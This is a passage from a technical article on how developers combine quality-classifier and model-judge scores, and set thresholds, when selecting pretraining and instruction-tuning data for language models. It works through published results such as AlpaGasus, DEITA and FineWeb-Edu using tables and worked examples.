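The combination rule explains only part of GneissWeb's advantage over FineWeb. Emami Gohari and colleagues report in the conference abstract that 7-billion-parameter models trained on GneissWeb beat those trained on FineWeb by 2.73 points on the 11 tasks. But in a separate test with 1.4-billion-parameter models, removing repeated passages raised the average by 1.4 points without any of the quality filters, while the full recipe raised it by 2.1 points.

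A strict filter can also beat a lenient combination. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 61.4% on the 11 tasks after training on 350 billion tokens from DCLM's corpus, and 58.4% after training on the same number from GneissWeb. GneissWeb has more than twice as many tokens as DCLM's corpus, but training runs of this length are too short to show that advantage.

### Merging rankings, and reading the disagreements

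A developer can also merge the classifiers' rankings, so that how highly each one ranks a document counts. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) ranks documents jointly by FineWeb-Edu's score and a new score based on the neurons that a document activates in a language model. The joint ranking beat FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone by 1.8% on average. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 35.4%, compared with 34.7% and 34.3% for the two scores alone. These results support combining scores that measure different things, but they don't compare a joint ranking with a union or an intersection.

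Training a model for every possible rule takes a lot of compute, but a developer can learn much of what matters by reading samples of the pages on which the classifiers disagree, since a union and an intersection with the same thresholds differ only on those pages. The developer should take a separate sample of the pages that each classifier alone approves. If the pages that only DCLM's classifier approves are mostly good and those that only FineWeb-Edu's approves are mostly poor, the developer could accept any page that DCLM's classifier approves and require a higher score for pages that only FineWeb-Edu's approves.

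## How are model judges' scores combined to choose instruction data?

A developer choosing instruction data often starts with between 50,000 and a few hundred thousand examples, compared with billions of pages in a web crawl, and often keeps only 1,000 to 10,000. Wrongly admitting 1,000 examples would hardly change a web corpus of that size but could fill an entire instruction dataset. It makes sense to score each request and its response separately, because a difficult request may come with a bad answer.

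### One score and a cutoff

The simplest method uses one judge score and a fixed threshold. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, applied it to Alpaca, a set of 52,002 examples with responses written by an older OpenAI model. They asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each response from 0 to 5, then kept the set

S = {x : G(x) ≥ τ}

where G(x) is ChatGPT's score and τ is the threshold. With τ = 4.5, this left 9,229 examples.

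GPT-4 preferred the answers of models trained on this subset to those of models trained on all of Alpaca or on 9,000 random examples. Three people also compared the two 13-billion-parameter models' answers to 160 requests. By majority vote, they preferred the model trained on the subset 63 times and the one trained on all of Alpaca 33 times, with 64 ties. On MMLU's exam questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower when trained on the subset (38.8%) than on the full dataset (40.9%), but higher than when trained on the random examples (36.9%).

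Lowering the threshold to 4.0 kept about 39,000 examples. About 30,000 examples, more than half the dataset, therefore scored at least 4 but below 4.5, and probably nearly all of them scored exactly 4. No threshold could have selected 20,000 examples. A developer who wanted that many would have to take the 9,229 with the highest scores and choose the other 54% from the many examples tied at 4, perhaps in file order.

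Newer judges also produce ties. *Less is More* scored 10,000 scientific abstracts on how well their papers supported them. Two of its four metrics, G-Eval and FineSurE, use Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, and each gave full marks to at least a tenth of the abstracts it scored.

### Comparing versions, then multiplying

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, found that ChatGPT gives most examples similar scores when it scores them one at a time. In their method, DEITA, ChatGPT instead rewrote each of 2,000 requests five times, making it more complex each time, then ranked and scored all six versions together. They did the same with responses of increasing quality. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models to predict these scores, which made it affordable to score a whole pool.

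Each score was tested alone by using it to select 6,000 examples, training a 13-billion-parameter model on them, and evaluating the model on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades replies from 1 to 10. The tests used two pools, one of about 300,000 fairly good examples and a weaker one of 100,000.

| Selection method | Better pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| ChatGPT's direct complexity score, 50,000 examples | 5.16 | 4.87 |
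| ChatGPT's direct quality score, 50,000 examples | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| DEITA complexity, 50,000 examples | 5.73 | 5.29 |
| DEITA quality, 50,000 examples | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| DEITA complexity, whole pool | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| DEITA quality, whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |

Direct scoring did worse than random selection in all four comparisons. DEITA's scores did better, but on the better pool they only roughly matched random selection when limited to the same 50,000 examples. Much of their advantage on that pool came from the fact that they took little enough compute to run on every example.

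The full method ranks examples by

score(x) = complexity(x) × quality(x)

It then goes down the ranking and adds each example unless its embedding is too similar to that of one already chosen. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on 6,000 examples selected this way scored 7.22 on MT-Bench, roughly matching or beating leading open models trained on more than ten times as much instruction data.

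A product punishes a low score more than a sum does, as these invented examples show.

| Example | Complexity | Quality | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard request, poor answer | 9 | 2 | 11 | 18 |
| Fairly hard request, passable answer | 7 | 4 | 11 | 28 |
| Ordinary request, decent answer | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

The hard request with the poor answer ties for first place when the scores are added, but comes last when they are multiplied. Raising its quality from 2 to 3 would add 9 to the product, while raising its complexity from 9 to 10 would add only 2. Multiplying suits instruction data because training on a hard request with a wrong answer teaches the model the wrong answer.

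When scores are multiplied together, the ranking of examples can depend on where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 10, an example with scores of 10 and 2 ranks above one with scores of 6 and 3, by 20 to 18. If the developer renumbers the scale from 0 to 9, the first example's scores become 9 and 1 and the second's become 5 and 2, so the second ranks higher, by 10 to 9. Adding the scores would give the same ranking on both scales. Multiplying one of the scores by a weight doesn't change a product's ranking, because it multiplies every example's product by the same amount.

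### Choosing rules that don't repeat one another

A developer can ask a judge for dozens of scores instead of two, but many will overlap and count the same property several times. In *Rule-based Data Selection for Large Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to pick a set of rules with little overlap. They tested the method on general text instead of instruction pairs, though it works with any judge scores.

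1. GPT-4 writes 50 rules for a task, such as "the text should be free of spelling errors".
2. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scores 10,000 documents from 0 to 1 on each rule.
3. A determinantal point process, a random procedure that favours sets of dissimilar items, picks 10 of the rules.
4. The judge scores every document on those 10 rules and the method averages the scores.
5. The method draws documents at random, with a probability proportional to eᵛ, where v is the document's average score.

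The third step can be worked through with two rules. Let a and b be their lists of scores for the same documents, and let a·b be the total from multiplying the two scores for each document and adding the results. The chance of picking both rules is proportional to the determinant

D = (a·a)(b·b) − (a·b)²

If we draw the two lists as arrows, D is the square of the area of the parallelogram between them. It is zero when the arrows point the same way. Suppose a spelling rule gives four documents the scores (1, 1, 0, 0). The table shows the determinant D when this rule is paired with each of three others.

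| Second rule | Scores | a·b | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grammar | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Factual accuracy | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| Informal tone | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 4 |

The method would never pick spelling and grammar together here, because they give identical scores. It most favours pairing spelling with informal tone, which gives exactly the opposite scores. Averaging those two would give every document 0.5 and make the ranking useless. This happens because the formula uses raw scores instead of their differences from the average. The problem is probably small in practice, because rules for good text seldom give completely opposite scores. The formula also favours lenient rules, since high scores make a·a larger.

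Li, Gao and colleagues selected 20,000 documents from a million for each of five purposes. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model for the first three columns of the table and an 8-billion-parameter one for maths and code. The figures are average benchmark scores in percent.

| Selection method | General | Film reviews | Medicine | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 42.5 | 43.9 | 28.9 | 38.2 | 38.7 |
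| One overall judge score | 42.6 | 51.1 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 45.9 |
| Average of all 50 rules | 42.7 | 51.0 | 29.6 | 38.5 | 45.8 |
| Average of 10 random rules | 42.8 | 51.7 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 46.0 |
| Average of 10 rules chosen by determinant | 43.2 | 53.5 | 31.6 | 40.8 | 48.6 |

Averaging the scores from 50 rules was no better than asking the judge for one overall score, as we would expect if most of the rules measure the same thing. The 10 rules chosen by determinant gave the best result in every column.

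However, it is hard to see how the choice of rules could matter this much. An average score lies between 0 and 1, so the best possible document is only e (about 2.7) times as likely to be drawn as the worst. If the averages were spread evenly over that range, the selected documents would average 0.58, compared with 0.50 for the pool. A selection this close to random shouldn't differ much from one set of rules to another, unless the researchers widened the range of scores first.

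In a separate test on 50 documents, sets of less correlated rules came closer to GPT-4's ranking. This supports removing overlap between rules, but the test uses another model judge's ranking as the ground truth.

### Scoring each task differently

Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025), in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, sort examples into seven kinds of task, including maths, coding and factual questions, and score quality differently depending on the kind. Most other judges apply the same criteria to every kind of task.

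A maths solution gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. For code, a reviewing model decides whether the program works and suggests a corrected version, and larger corrections lower the score. The reviewer was right about 70% of the time on a test set of 1,000 problems. For a request with explicit constraints, such as a word limit, the score is m × (m/n), where n is the number of constraints and m is the number the response meets.

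The constraint formula rewards demanding requests as well as good answers. A response that meets three of six constraints scores 1.5, so it can outrank a response that meets the only constraint it was given, which scores 1.

The difficulty score comes from a model trained on how 18 language models performed on 20,000 examples. Like DEITA, the method multiplies difficulty by quality. It first rescales each score so that the 1st percentile becomes 0 and the 99th becomes 1. An example at the 1st percentile on either score gets a product of zero, which in effect vetoes the very worst examples. The method then sets a quota for each task, groups similar examples into clusters, and takes the best example from each cluster if it is good enough. It fills any remaining places with the highest-scoring examples.

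Mirza and colleagues selected 100,000 examples from 707,000 and trained five models with 1.7 to 10 billion parameters. On average over 13 benchmarks, their method beat random selection, DEITA and training on the whole pool. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, 50,000 examples were enough to beat the whole pool.

They also built a pool in which two of the seven tasks made up nearly all the examples, and selected 25,000 from it. Their quotas restored the balance between tasks, but no method did better than random selection. They tried only one such pool, so the result may not apply to other kinds of imbalance.

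### Using the answers of many models

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CROWDSELECT*, score a request by how 19 language models answered it. They use reward models, which learn to predict which responses people prefer, to score every answer, and then calculate three signals:

- **Difficulty** is the average score with its sign reversed, so it is high when most models answer badly.
- **Separability** is the variance of the scores.
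- **Stability** measures how closely the ranking of models by score matches their ranking by size, averaged over five model families.

The method converts each signal to a rank between 0 and 1 and adds the ranks with weights of 1, 1 and 2. It calculates z-scores and applies min-max scaling first, but these don't affect the ranks because they preserve the order. It then draws equally from 10 clusters of similar requests until it has 1,000 requests, and pairs each with its highest-scoring answer.

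The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been instruction-tuned. Arena-Hard gives the percentage of difficult requests on which a judge prefers the model to a baseline.

| Selection method | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.36 | 74.8 |
| Random within 10 clusters | 6.44 | 80.9 |
| Random within 30 clusters | 6.72 | 83.2 |
| Weights of −1, −1 and 2 | 6.84 | 84.8 |
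| Weights of 1, 1 and 2 | 7.10 | 85.5 |

On Arena-Hard, drawing at random from 10 clusters gave more than half of the full method's improvement, and drawing from 30 gave nearly four-fifths. Variety in the requests may therefore matter more than the three signals. The result with negative weights also counts against the method, because it was nearly as good. Those weights favor easy requests that all the models answer about equally well, the opposite of what the difficulty and separability signals are meant to select.

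The researchers compared nine sets of weights on the same benchmarks they used for their main results, so the best set probably looks better than it is. They tested the method on four models, and this is the only one where it came first on both benchmarks.

### Screening with one score and reranking with others

Running several judges on every example can take too much compute, so *Less is More* first screens its 100,000 papers with AlignScore, a model that estimates how well an article supports its abstract. It then reranks the best 10,000 by their average percentile across AlignScore and the three other metrics.

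The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each selection and scored its summaries of 500 other articles with the same four metrics.

| Training data | AlignScore | SummaC | G-Eval | FineSurE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5,000 | 0.825 | 0.392 | 0.843 | 0.913 |
| Top 5,000 by AlignScore | 0.883 | 0.398 | 0.849 | 0.957 |
| Screened, then reranked 5,000 | 0.876 | 0.406 | 0.861 | 0.961 |
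| All 100,000 | 0.828 | 0.391 | 0.874 | 0.935 |

Reranking raised three of the metrics slightly and lowered AlignScore. The screen had already produced most of the gain over random selection, except on SummaC and G-Eval.

The choice of screening metric matters because the screen is a hard veto, and reranking can't recover the abstracts it discards. AlignScore's correlations with the other three metrics were only 0.07 to 0.29, so it must have discarded many abstracts that the others would have ranked highly. A looser screen would lose fewer of them, but the slower metrics would then have more abstracts to score.

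Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, use two stages to deal with a different problem, which is that an example may pass a cutoff by luck. Their score doesn't come from a judge. It uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to calculate

score = perplexity of the response given the request / perplexity of the response alone

A score just below 1 means the request hardly helps GPT-2 predict the response, which the method treats as a sign of a harder and more useful example. The method discards examples that score 1 or more. Small changes in wording can change the score a lot. In one request for the average of four numbers, replacing "average" with "mean" made it drop sharply.

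T-SHIRT makes small random changes to the numbers that represent each word and recalculates each example's score 30 times. It selects twice as many examples as it needs by average score, then keeps the half whose scores varied least. When scoring, it also ignores the response tokens that the request affects least.

The stability check alone raised the average on six benchmarks from 60.0% to 60.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 70.5% to 70.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Choosing the examples with the most variable scores lowered the average by 2.3 to 4.9 points. The check therefore seems to work mainly by removing bad examples. A developer could test a judge similarly by rewording each example slightly and collecting several scores.

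### A shared taste for length

Fu and colleagues also compared several methods on Alpaca-GPT-4, a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4. Each method selected 5% of the 52,000 examples. The table gives the average over eight benchmarks, and the average without GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

| Selection method | Llama, all eight | Llama, without GSM8K | Qwen, all eight | Qwen, without GSM8K |
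|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 examples | 42.2 | 43.6 | 52.5 | 49.0 |
| Random | 43.0 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 52.1 |
| DEITA | 45.6 | 45.5 | 56.0 | 52.2 |
| Longest responses | 46.8 | 46.2 | 56.9 | 52.9 |
| T-SHIRT | 47.7 | 46.8 | 57.5 | 53.3 |

Picking the longest responses requires no judge and almost no compute, and it beat DEITA on both models. Liu and colleagues' own results were somewhat similar on their weaker pool, where the longest responses produced an MT-Bench score of 5.65, almost equal to the 5.67 from their trained quality score.

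Model judges may score longer examples higher even when they aren't instructed to. Mirza and colleagues found that DEITA's complexity score rises strongly with the length of the request. DEITA also sums the complexity scores of a conversation's turns, so a long chat can get a high total even if every turn is simple. When Mirza and colleagues ran DEITA on their pool of eight datasets, most of its selection came from two, one of which averages 4.5 turns per conversation.

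If complexity and quality scores both rise with length, multiplying them increases the bias toward long examples. An example that scores twice as high on both because it is long gets four times the combined score. DEITA's diversity check doesn't correct this, since long examples can differ from one another in subject. A developer could instead rank examples only against others of similar length.

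Rewarding polish is more dangerous than rewarding length, since a longer answer may be more thorough. Chen and colleagues warn that strong models can write eloquent answers that are wrong in ways people find hard to spot, and a judge can miss the same errors. Scores that check correctness directly, like those for maths and code in the method by Mirza and colleagues, are less prone to this problem, but the reviewer in that method is only 70% accurate.

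### Judges that grade their own choices

A selection method can also look good because the evaluation favors the same kind of output as the judge that chose the data. *Less is More* trained separate models on the top 1,000 examples by each of the four metrics. Among the fine-tuned models, the one trained on AlignScore's selections got the highest AlignScore, and the same was true for SummaC and G-Eval. The exception was FineSurE, which gave a slightly higher score to the model trained on AlignScore's selections. These models may have learned to write better summaries, or just summaries that score well on the metric used to select their data. The study had no human evaluation to distinguish between these explanations.

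The early studies also used similar models for selection and testing. *AlpaGasus* used ChatGPT to choose the data and GPT-4 to compare the results, so the small human study is important. *CROWDSELECT* chose data with reward models and tested it with DeepSeek-V3, a judge from a different developer. This is better, but two models trained on human preferences can still both favor long or tidy answers.

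Such a test can also hide real differences. In experiments by Mirza and colleagues, the selection methods scored about the same on MT-Bench, and their own method only matched random selection. They suspect this is because every selection contained responses written by GPT-4, and judges from the same model family are known to favour such responses.

### Random selection and training settings

Tests with fixed answers avoid these biases but can mislead in other ways. In the Alpaca-GPT-4 comparison, the Qwen model trained on random examples scored only 33% on GSM8K, while those trained on the whole dataset or on any other selection scored at least 77%. Training on 2,600 ordinary examples is unlikely to have damaged the model's arithmetic, so the low score may be due to how it presented its answers. Without GSM8K, DEITA's lead over random selection on Qwen falls from 6.3 points to about 0.2,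 and T-SHIRT's falls from 7.8 to 1.2. Mirza and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Diddee and Ippolito that found many elaborate methods barely beat random selection under realistic conditions.

The settings used in training can matter more than the data. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, compared LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that people selected by hand, with the 1,000 examples in Alpaca that have the longest responses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each set with 16 combinations of settings, using two options each for the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size and the number of passes through the data. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers.

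The Alpaca examples did better in at least five of the combinations, and LIMA did better in at least two. A researcher could therefore have reported either dataset as the better one by picking the settings. Changing only the settings also made a large difference. On 180 requests, one model trained on LIMA beat another LIMA-trained model by 146 to 27.

Moon and colleagues also listed ten earlier studies that trained this model on 1,000 examples. Seven of them used three passes through the data, but 15 passes gave much better results in the new experiments. Some published comparisons may therefore show which dataset is better for an undertrained model.

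They recommend finding the best settings for each dataset separately and then comparing the results. With those settings, the longest Alpaca responses outperformed LIMA. The extra training takes little compute compared with pretraining, since each run uses only 1,000 examples, and the same compute budget could cover training on several random selections as a baseline. If random selections of the same size differ from one another by a point, a one-point gain from a new way of combining scores is very weak evidence that it works better.

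## How far does the kept set change when a threshold moves?

Developers often copy a threshold from an older corpus, round it, or keep it after retraining the classifier that produces the scores. The effect of these choices on the kept set depends mainly on how many documents score close to the threshold.

### Counting the documents near the cutoff

Let R(t) be the share of a pool that scores at least t, and let f(t) be the density of scores at t. The density is roughly the share of documents in a narrow band around t, divided by the width of the band. If a developer lowers the cutoff by a small amount δ, then

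change in retention ≈ f(t) × δ

Dividing by R(t) gives the change relative to the size of the kept set:

growth of the kept set ≈ δ × f(t) / R(t)

Suppose 10% of a pool scores 3.0 or more and another 2% scores between 2.9 and 3.0. Lowering the cutoff to 2.9 raises retention from 10% to 12% of the pool, which makes the kept set a fifth larger.

If the scores follow a normal distribution and we measure them in standard deviations, f(t)/R(t) equals z/p, the quantity I from the animal-breeding formulas. This ratio rises as selection gets stricter. The table shows the exact effect of moving the cutoff by 0.1 standard deviations.

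| Share kept at first | Share kept after lowering the cutoff | Growth of the kept set | Shrinkage after raising the cutoff instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.0% | 8% | 8% |
| 10% | 11.9% | 19% | 16% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 30% | 24% |

The lenient filter gains the most documents, 4% of the pool compared with 0.3% for the strictest, but the strictest filter's kept set grows the most relative to its size. The relative change matters more because a model trains only on the kept set.

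Moving the cutoff also changes the number of kept pages by a larger percentage for a group of writers whose scores are lower on average. In the earlier example, a group scores half a standard deviation below everyone else, and a single cutoff keeps the top 10% of the pool. Lowering this cutoff by 0.1 standard deviations increases the group's kept pages by 23% and everyone else's by 18%.

### Moving several cutoffs together

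In a pass-all cascade, lowering one cutoff brings back a document only if it passes all the other rules. The density that matters for each cutoff is therefore that of the documents that pass everything else. If gᵢ is this density at cutoff i, as a share of the whole pool, then

change in retention ≈ δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + … + δₙgₙ

When the rules are independent, the growth factors multiply. The table compares chains of equally strict rules with normally distributed scores, where every chain keeps 10% of the pool.

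| Number of rules | Share each rule keeps | Growth of the kept set if every cutoff falls by 0.1 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% |
| 2 | 32% | 24% |
| 4 | 56% | 31% |
| 8 | 75% | 38% |

In the longest chain, each rule lets through only 4% more documents than before, but the eight increases compound, so the kept set grows by 38%. If all eight rules rejected the same documents, the chain would behave like a single rule and the kept set would grow by 19%.

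Developers rarely lower eight cutoffs at once on purpose, but a change earlier in the pipeline can have the same effect. For example, a text extractor that removes more menus from each page could raise most of the quality scores together.

### Scores that come in clumps

These formulas assume that scores are spread smoothly. With whole-number scores, moving the cutoff from 3.0 to 2.1 changes nothing, and moving it to 2.0 admits every document that scored 2. The kept set also changed in jumps with Alpaca's accuracy ratings, since more than half the examples probably scored exactly 4.

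Scores with many decimal places can have clumps too. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Token-Level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-Tuning Datasets*, filter individual tokens instead of whole examples. During fine-tuning, their method ignores any token in a response that scores too low on at least one of three measures:

- how much weight the model's attention mechanism gives the token
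- how hard the model finds it to predict
- how close its meaning is to the subject of the task

A slight increase in the attention threshold removed over 70% of the tokens, probably because many tokens share the same few attention scores. The difficulty scores are spread more evenly, and moving the difficulty threshold by one percentage point of predicted probability affected only about 2% of tokens.

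### FineWeb-Edu with a cutoff of 2 or 3

FineWeb-Edu's usual cutoff of 3 out of 5 leaves 1.3 trillion tokens. Lowering it to 2 leaves 5.4 trillion, about four times as many.

The two versions keep about 9% and 36% of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. If the scores followed a bell curve, these shares would put the cutoffs one standard deviation apart, and lowering the cutoff from 3 to 2.9 would add about 250 billion tokens, enlarging the kept set by nearly a fifth. The density formula is reliable only for small moves. For a full point, it gives a corpus of 3.7 trillion tokens instead of the actual 5.4 trillion, because it ignores that scores become more common towards the middle of the curve.

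Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each version, using the same setup as in their classifier tests. The table gives percent accuracy on some of their ten tests.

| Test | Cutoff of 3 | Cutoff of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (endings for everyday scenes) | 70.7 | 75.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 48.0 | 44.7 |
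| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 42.9 | 42.4 |
| Average of all ten tests | 53.2 | 53.2 |

Quadrupling the corpus left the average score unchanged, but scores on individual tests moved by 2.4 points on average. The looser corpus did better on everyday situations and the stricter one did better on science, as we might expect from a filter that favours teaching material. The CommonsenseQA result is less informative because guessing would score 20%, and there was only one model per corpus.

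The tie may also depend on how long the models train. With near-duplicates removed, the stricter version has about 0.2 trillion distinct tokens and the looser one has 1.1 trillion. Each model was trained on about 0.73 trillion tokens of web text, enough to repeat the stricter version's distinct text three or four times on average. A longer run would repeat it more, which is one reason the best cutoff depends on the training budget.

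### Three misplaced cutoffs

The developers of *Edu-QuRating* tested a wrong set of thresholds by accident. To build their scores, they had GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of educational texts on several criteria. They then trained a smaller model to give each text a score for each criterion, so that

chance that the judge prefers text 2 to text 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(s₁ − s₂))

Each prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. A fixed threshold therefore can't be carried over from one trained scorer to another, and the developers used percentiles instead.

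The intended rule required a document to score above the median on each of three criteria. It kept 51.94 million (16.12%) of the 322.25 million documents scored, which came from a version of FineWeb-Edu with extra deduplication. If the three scores were independent, the rule would have kept 12.5%, so the scores are somewhat correlated.

For one training run, the developers mistakenly used other cutoffs.

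| Score | Intended percentile | Percentile used by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 50 | 41.6 |
| Lesson engagement | 50 | 34.4 |
| Pedagogical structure | 50 | 69.6 |

They don't report how many documents passed the mistaken cutoffs. If the scores were independent, 11.6% of the pool would pass them, close to the 12.5% that would pass the intended cutoffs. But only 7.6% would pass both. The mistake would therefore remove 39% of the documents that the intended rule keeps, and 35% of the resulting set would be documents that the intended rule rejects. A developer who checked only the retention rate could miss the mistake.

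The developers then trained models with 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens each. Web text made up 70% of the training data, and the rest was the same mathematical text and Python code for every model. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

| Web text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.3806 |
| Intended cutoffs | 0.3903 |
| Mistaken cutoffs | 0.3962 |
| Half mistaken cutoffs, half DCLM | 0.3961 |

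Both sets of cutoffs beat FineWeb-Edu, mostly because of gains on ARC and HellaSwag, while MMLU scores hardly changed. The mistaken cutoffs did best by 0.6 points, but that gap is too small to show that the mistake improved the data or that pedagogical structure needs a stricter threshold than the other two scores. The developers trained only one model on each mixture, and their error bars account for the choice of test questions but not for random variation between training runs.

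### Carrying a threshold to another language

The same threshold can also have a different effect on different text. A limit on average word length that suits English will reject many ordinary pages in a language with longer words. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues compared five ways of adapting English thresholds to other languages.

The table applies them to an invented example. English pages have an average word length of 5 characters, with a standard deviation of 2, and the English rule rejects pages whose average is above 10. In the other language the average is 8, with the same standard deviation. Both distributions are bell curves.

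| Method | How it sets the new limit | New limit | Pages rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| English value | Uses the English limit unchanged | 10 | 16% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Places it the same number of standard deviations from the average | 13 | 0.6% |
| Quantile | Rejects the same share as in English | 13 | 0.6% |
| Tail | Rejects the most extreme 10% | 10.6 | 10% |
| Median ratio | Scales the English limit by the ratio of the medians | 16 | Almost none |

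The second and third methods agree here because the two distributions have the same shape, but the methods can disagree on real text. The result also depends on which corpus the developer uses to measure the distribution. Penedo and colleagues tried both Wikipedia and Common Crawl.

They trained 207 models on 29 billion tokens each, covering three groups of filters in nine languages. The best method for setting thresholds differed by group. The tail method worked best for FineWeb's own filters and the quantile method for MassiveText's quality rules, both with thresholds calculated on Wikipedia. For the repetition rules, the best method used the mean and standard deviation, calculated on Common Crawl. Applying no filter ranked last in all three groups.

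The size of the kept set didn't determine how the methods ranked. For FineWeb's filters, when both methods used Wikipedia, the tail method removed 40% of the data on average and had an average rank of 3.0 among eight options, while the mean-and-standard-deviation method removed 38% and had an average rank of 5.0. However, differences in rank can come from very small differences in score.

The density of language identification scores can vary greatly between languages. In Swahili, raising the minimum confidence from 0.167 to 0.186 increased the share of data removed from 30% to 50%. In Telugu, raising it from 0.701 to 0.996 increased the share only from 25% to 30%. Per unit of confidence, the Swahili change removed about 60 times as much of its pool as the Telugu change.

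This makes it risky to use a single threshold for every language. With FineWeb2's classifier, a cutoff of 0.7 would remove 3% of the Arabic data, 25% of the Telugu data and at least 70% of the Swahili data. FineWeb2 instead bases each language's cutoff on the median and standard deviation of its scores. The resulting cutoffs were in or very close to the best-scoring range for all nine languages except Chinese and Hindi.

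### Changes in the data and changes in the model

A large change in the kept set can leave a model's average score unchanged, as with FineWeb-Edu. When Penedo and colleagues raised the Arabic language threshold from 0.883 to 0.900, they removed only another 0.4% of the data, but the model's average score rose from 15.4% to 16.1%. Such a small change in the data is unlikely to have caused a 0.7-point gain, so most of the gain was probably random variation between runs.

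*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) measures some of this variation. Its classifiers' reference text includes exam questions and instruction data. The researchers drew a new random sample of classifier training examples from the same sources, kept the retention rate the same, and trained another 1-billion-parameter model on the new selection.

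Resampling the classifier's examples changed average accuracy by 0.3 points in Arabic and 0.8 points in French. Retraining the French language model on the original data with a different random seed changed accuracy by only 0.3 points. The 0.6-point gap between the two sets of cutoffs in *Edu-QuRating* is therefore within the range that resampling can produce.

Turki and colleagues conclude that the sample of reference examples strongly influences which areas of knowledge pass the filter. They infer this from changes in benchmark scores and didn't count the subjects in each kept set. This is plausible, because a sample with more chemistry questions could make the classifier favour chemistry pages. But one repeat with a new sample and one with a new training seed are weak evidence that the sample matters more than the seed.

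Classifiers that rank pages in nearly the same order can keep noticeably different sets. In the same study, a classifier trained on six Romance languages had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the one trained only on French. If both scores follow bell curves and each classifier keeps its top 10%, about 31% of the pages in one kept set will be missing from the other. The correlation over the whole pool comes partly from the many pages far from the cutoff.

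The token-filtering experiment shows how noise can make one threshold stand out. To avoid sudden jumps, Yang and colleagues varied the share of tokens removed under each of their three scores, leaving it unchanged or moving it 3% up or down. They tested all 27 combinations on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which they trained on about 600 maths problems.

Accuracy ranged from 44.3% to 56.2%, with the original thresholds scoring highest. The 26 neighbouring settings averaged 49.6% and showed no clear pattern. For example, raising all three removal rates produced 55.7%, but raising all except the task-relevance rate produced 47.3%. All 27 settings beat ordinary fine-tuning (42.9%), so removing some tokens probably helps. However, the average of the neighbouring settings suggests a gain of about 7 points, roughly half the 13.3 points from the original thresholds.

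### Why the best cutoff can be a broad range

In theory, a model's error should change little when a threshold moves slightly away from its best value. Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, provide a formula that makes this easy to see. They study a simple linear model that learns from pairs, such as images and captions. A share η of the n pairs match, and the rest are random mismatches. Without filtering, the model's error is proportional to

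1 / (η√n)

Doubling the share of matching pairs, η, halves the error, while doubling the number of pairs reduces it by 29%. Pareek and colleagues prove that filtering with a model trained on the same data makes the error depend less on η.

We can use the formula to estimate what happens as a filter gets stricter. Suppose 30% of the pairs match, and the filter's scores average 2 for matched pairs and 0 for mismatched pairs. Both groups' scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In the table, we treat the pairs that pass the filter as a new dataset with its own η and n.

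| Cutoff | Share of pairs kept | Matching pairs in the kept set | Error above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 56% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 64% | 2% |
| 1.15 | 33% | 73% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 82% | 2% |
| 2.0 | 17% | 90% | 14% |

Raising the cutoff from 0.8 to 1.5 shrinks the kept set by almost 40%, but the error stays within about 2% of the minimum. At the best cutoff, the benefit of adding more pairs exactly balances the harm from the extra mismatches, so adding or removing pairs near it hardly changes the error. Further from the best cutoff, the two effects no longer balance and the error rises faster.

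This calculation is simplified, since a real filter also changes what the matching pairs look like. Filtering text for a language model is even more complicated, because a document can be useful for one task and useless for another. A wide range of cutoffs may give the same average score, but a developer may still need to choose between a model that is better at science and one that is better at everyday situations.

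### Checking a threshold before using it

A developer can measure most of this sensitivity from saved scores, without training a language model:

1. **Calculate retention at a range of cutoffs.** Use both documents and tokens, and look for large groups of tied scores. If many documents share the score at the cutoff, decide how to break the tie instead of leaving it to file order.
2. **Move each cutoff separately, then all of them together.** A change of 0.1 standard deviations is a reasonable start. For each rule, count the documents near the cutoff that pass all the other rules, since these are the ones that will enter or leave the kept set.
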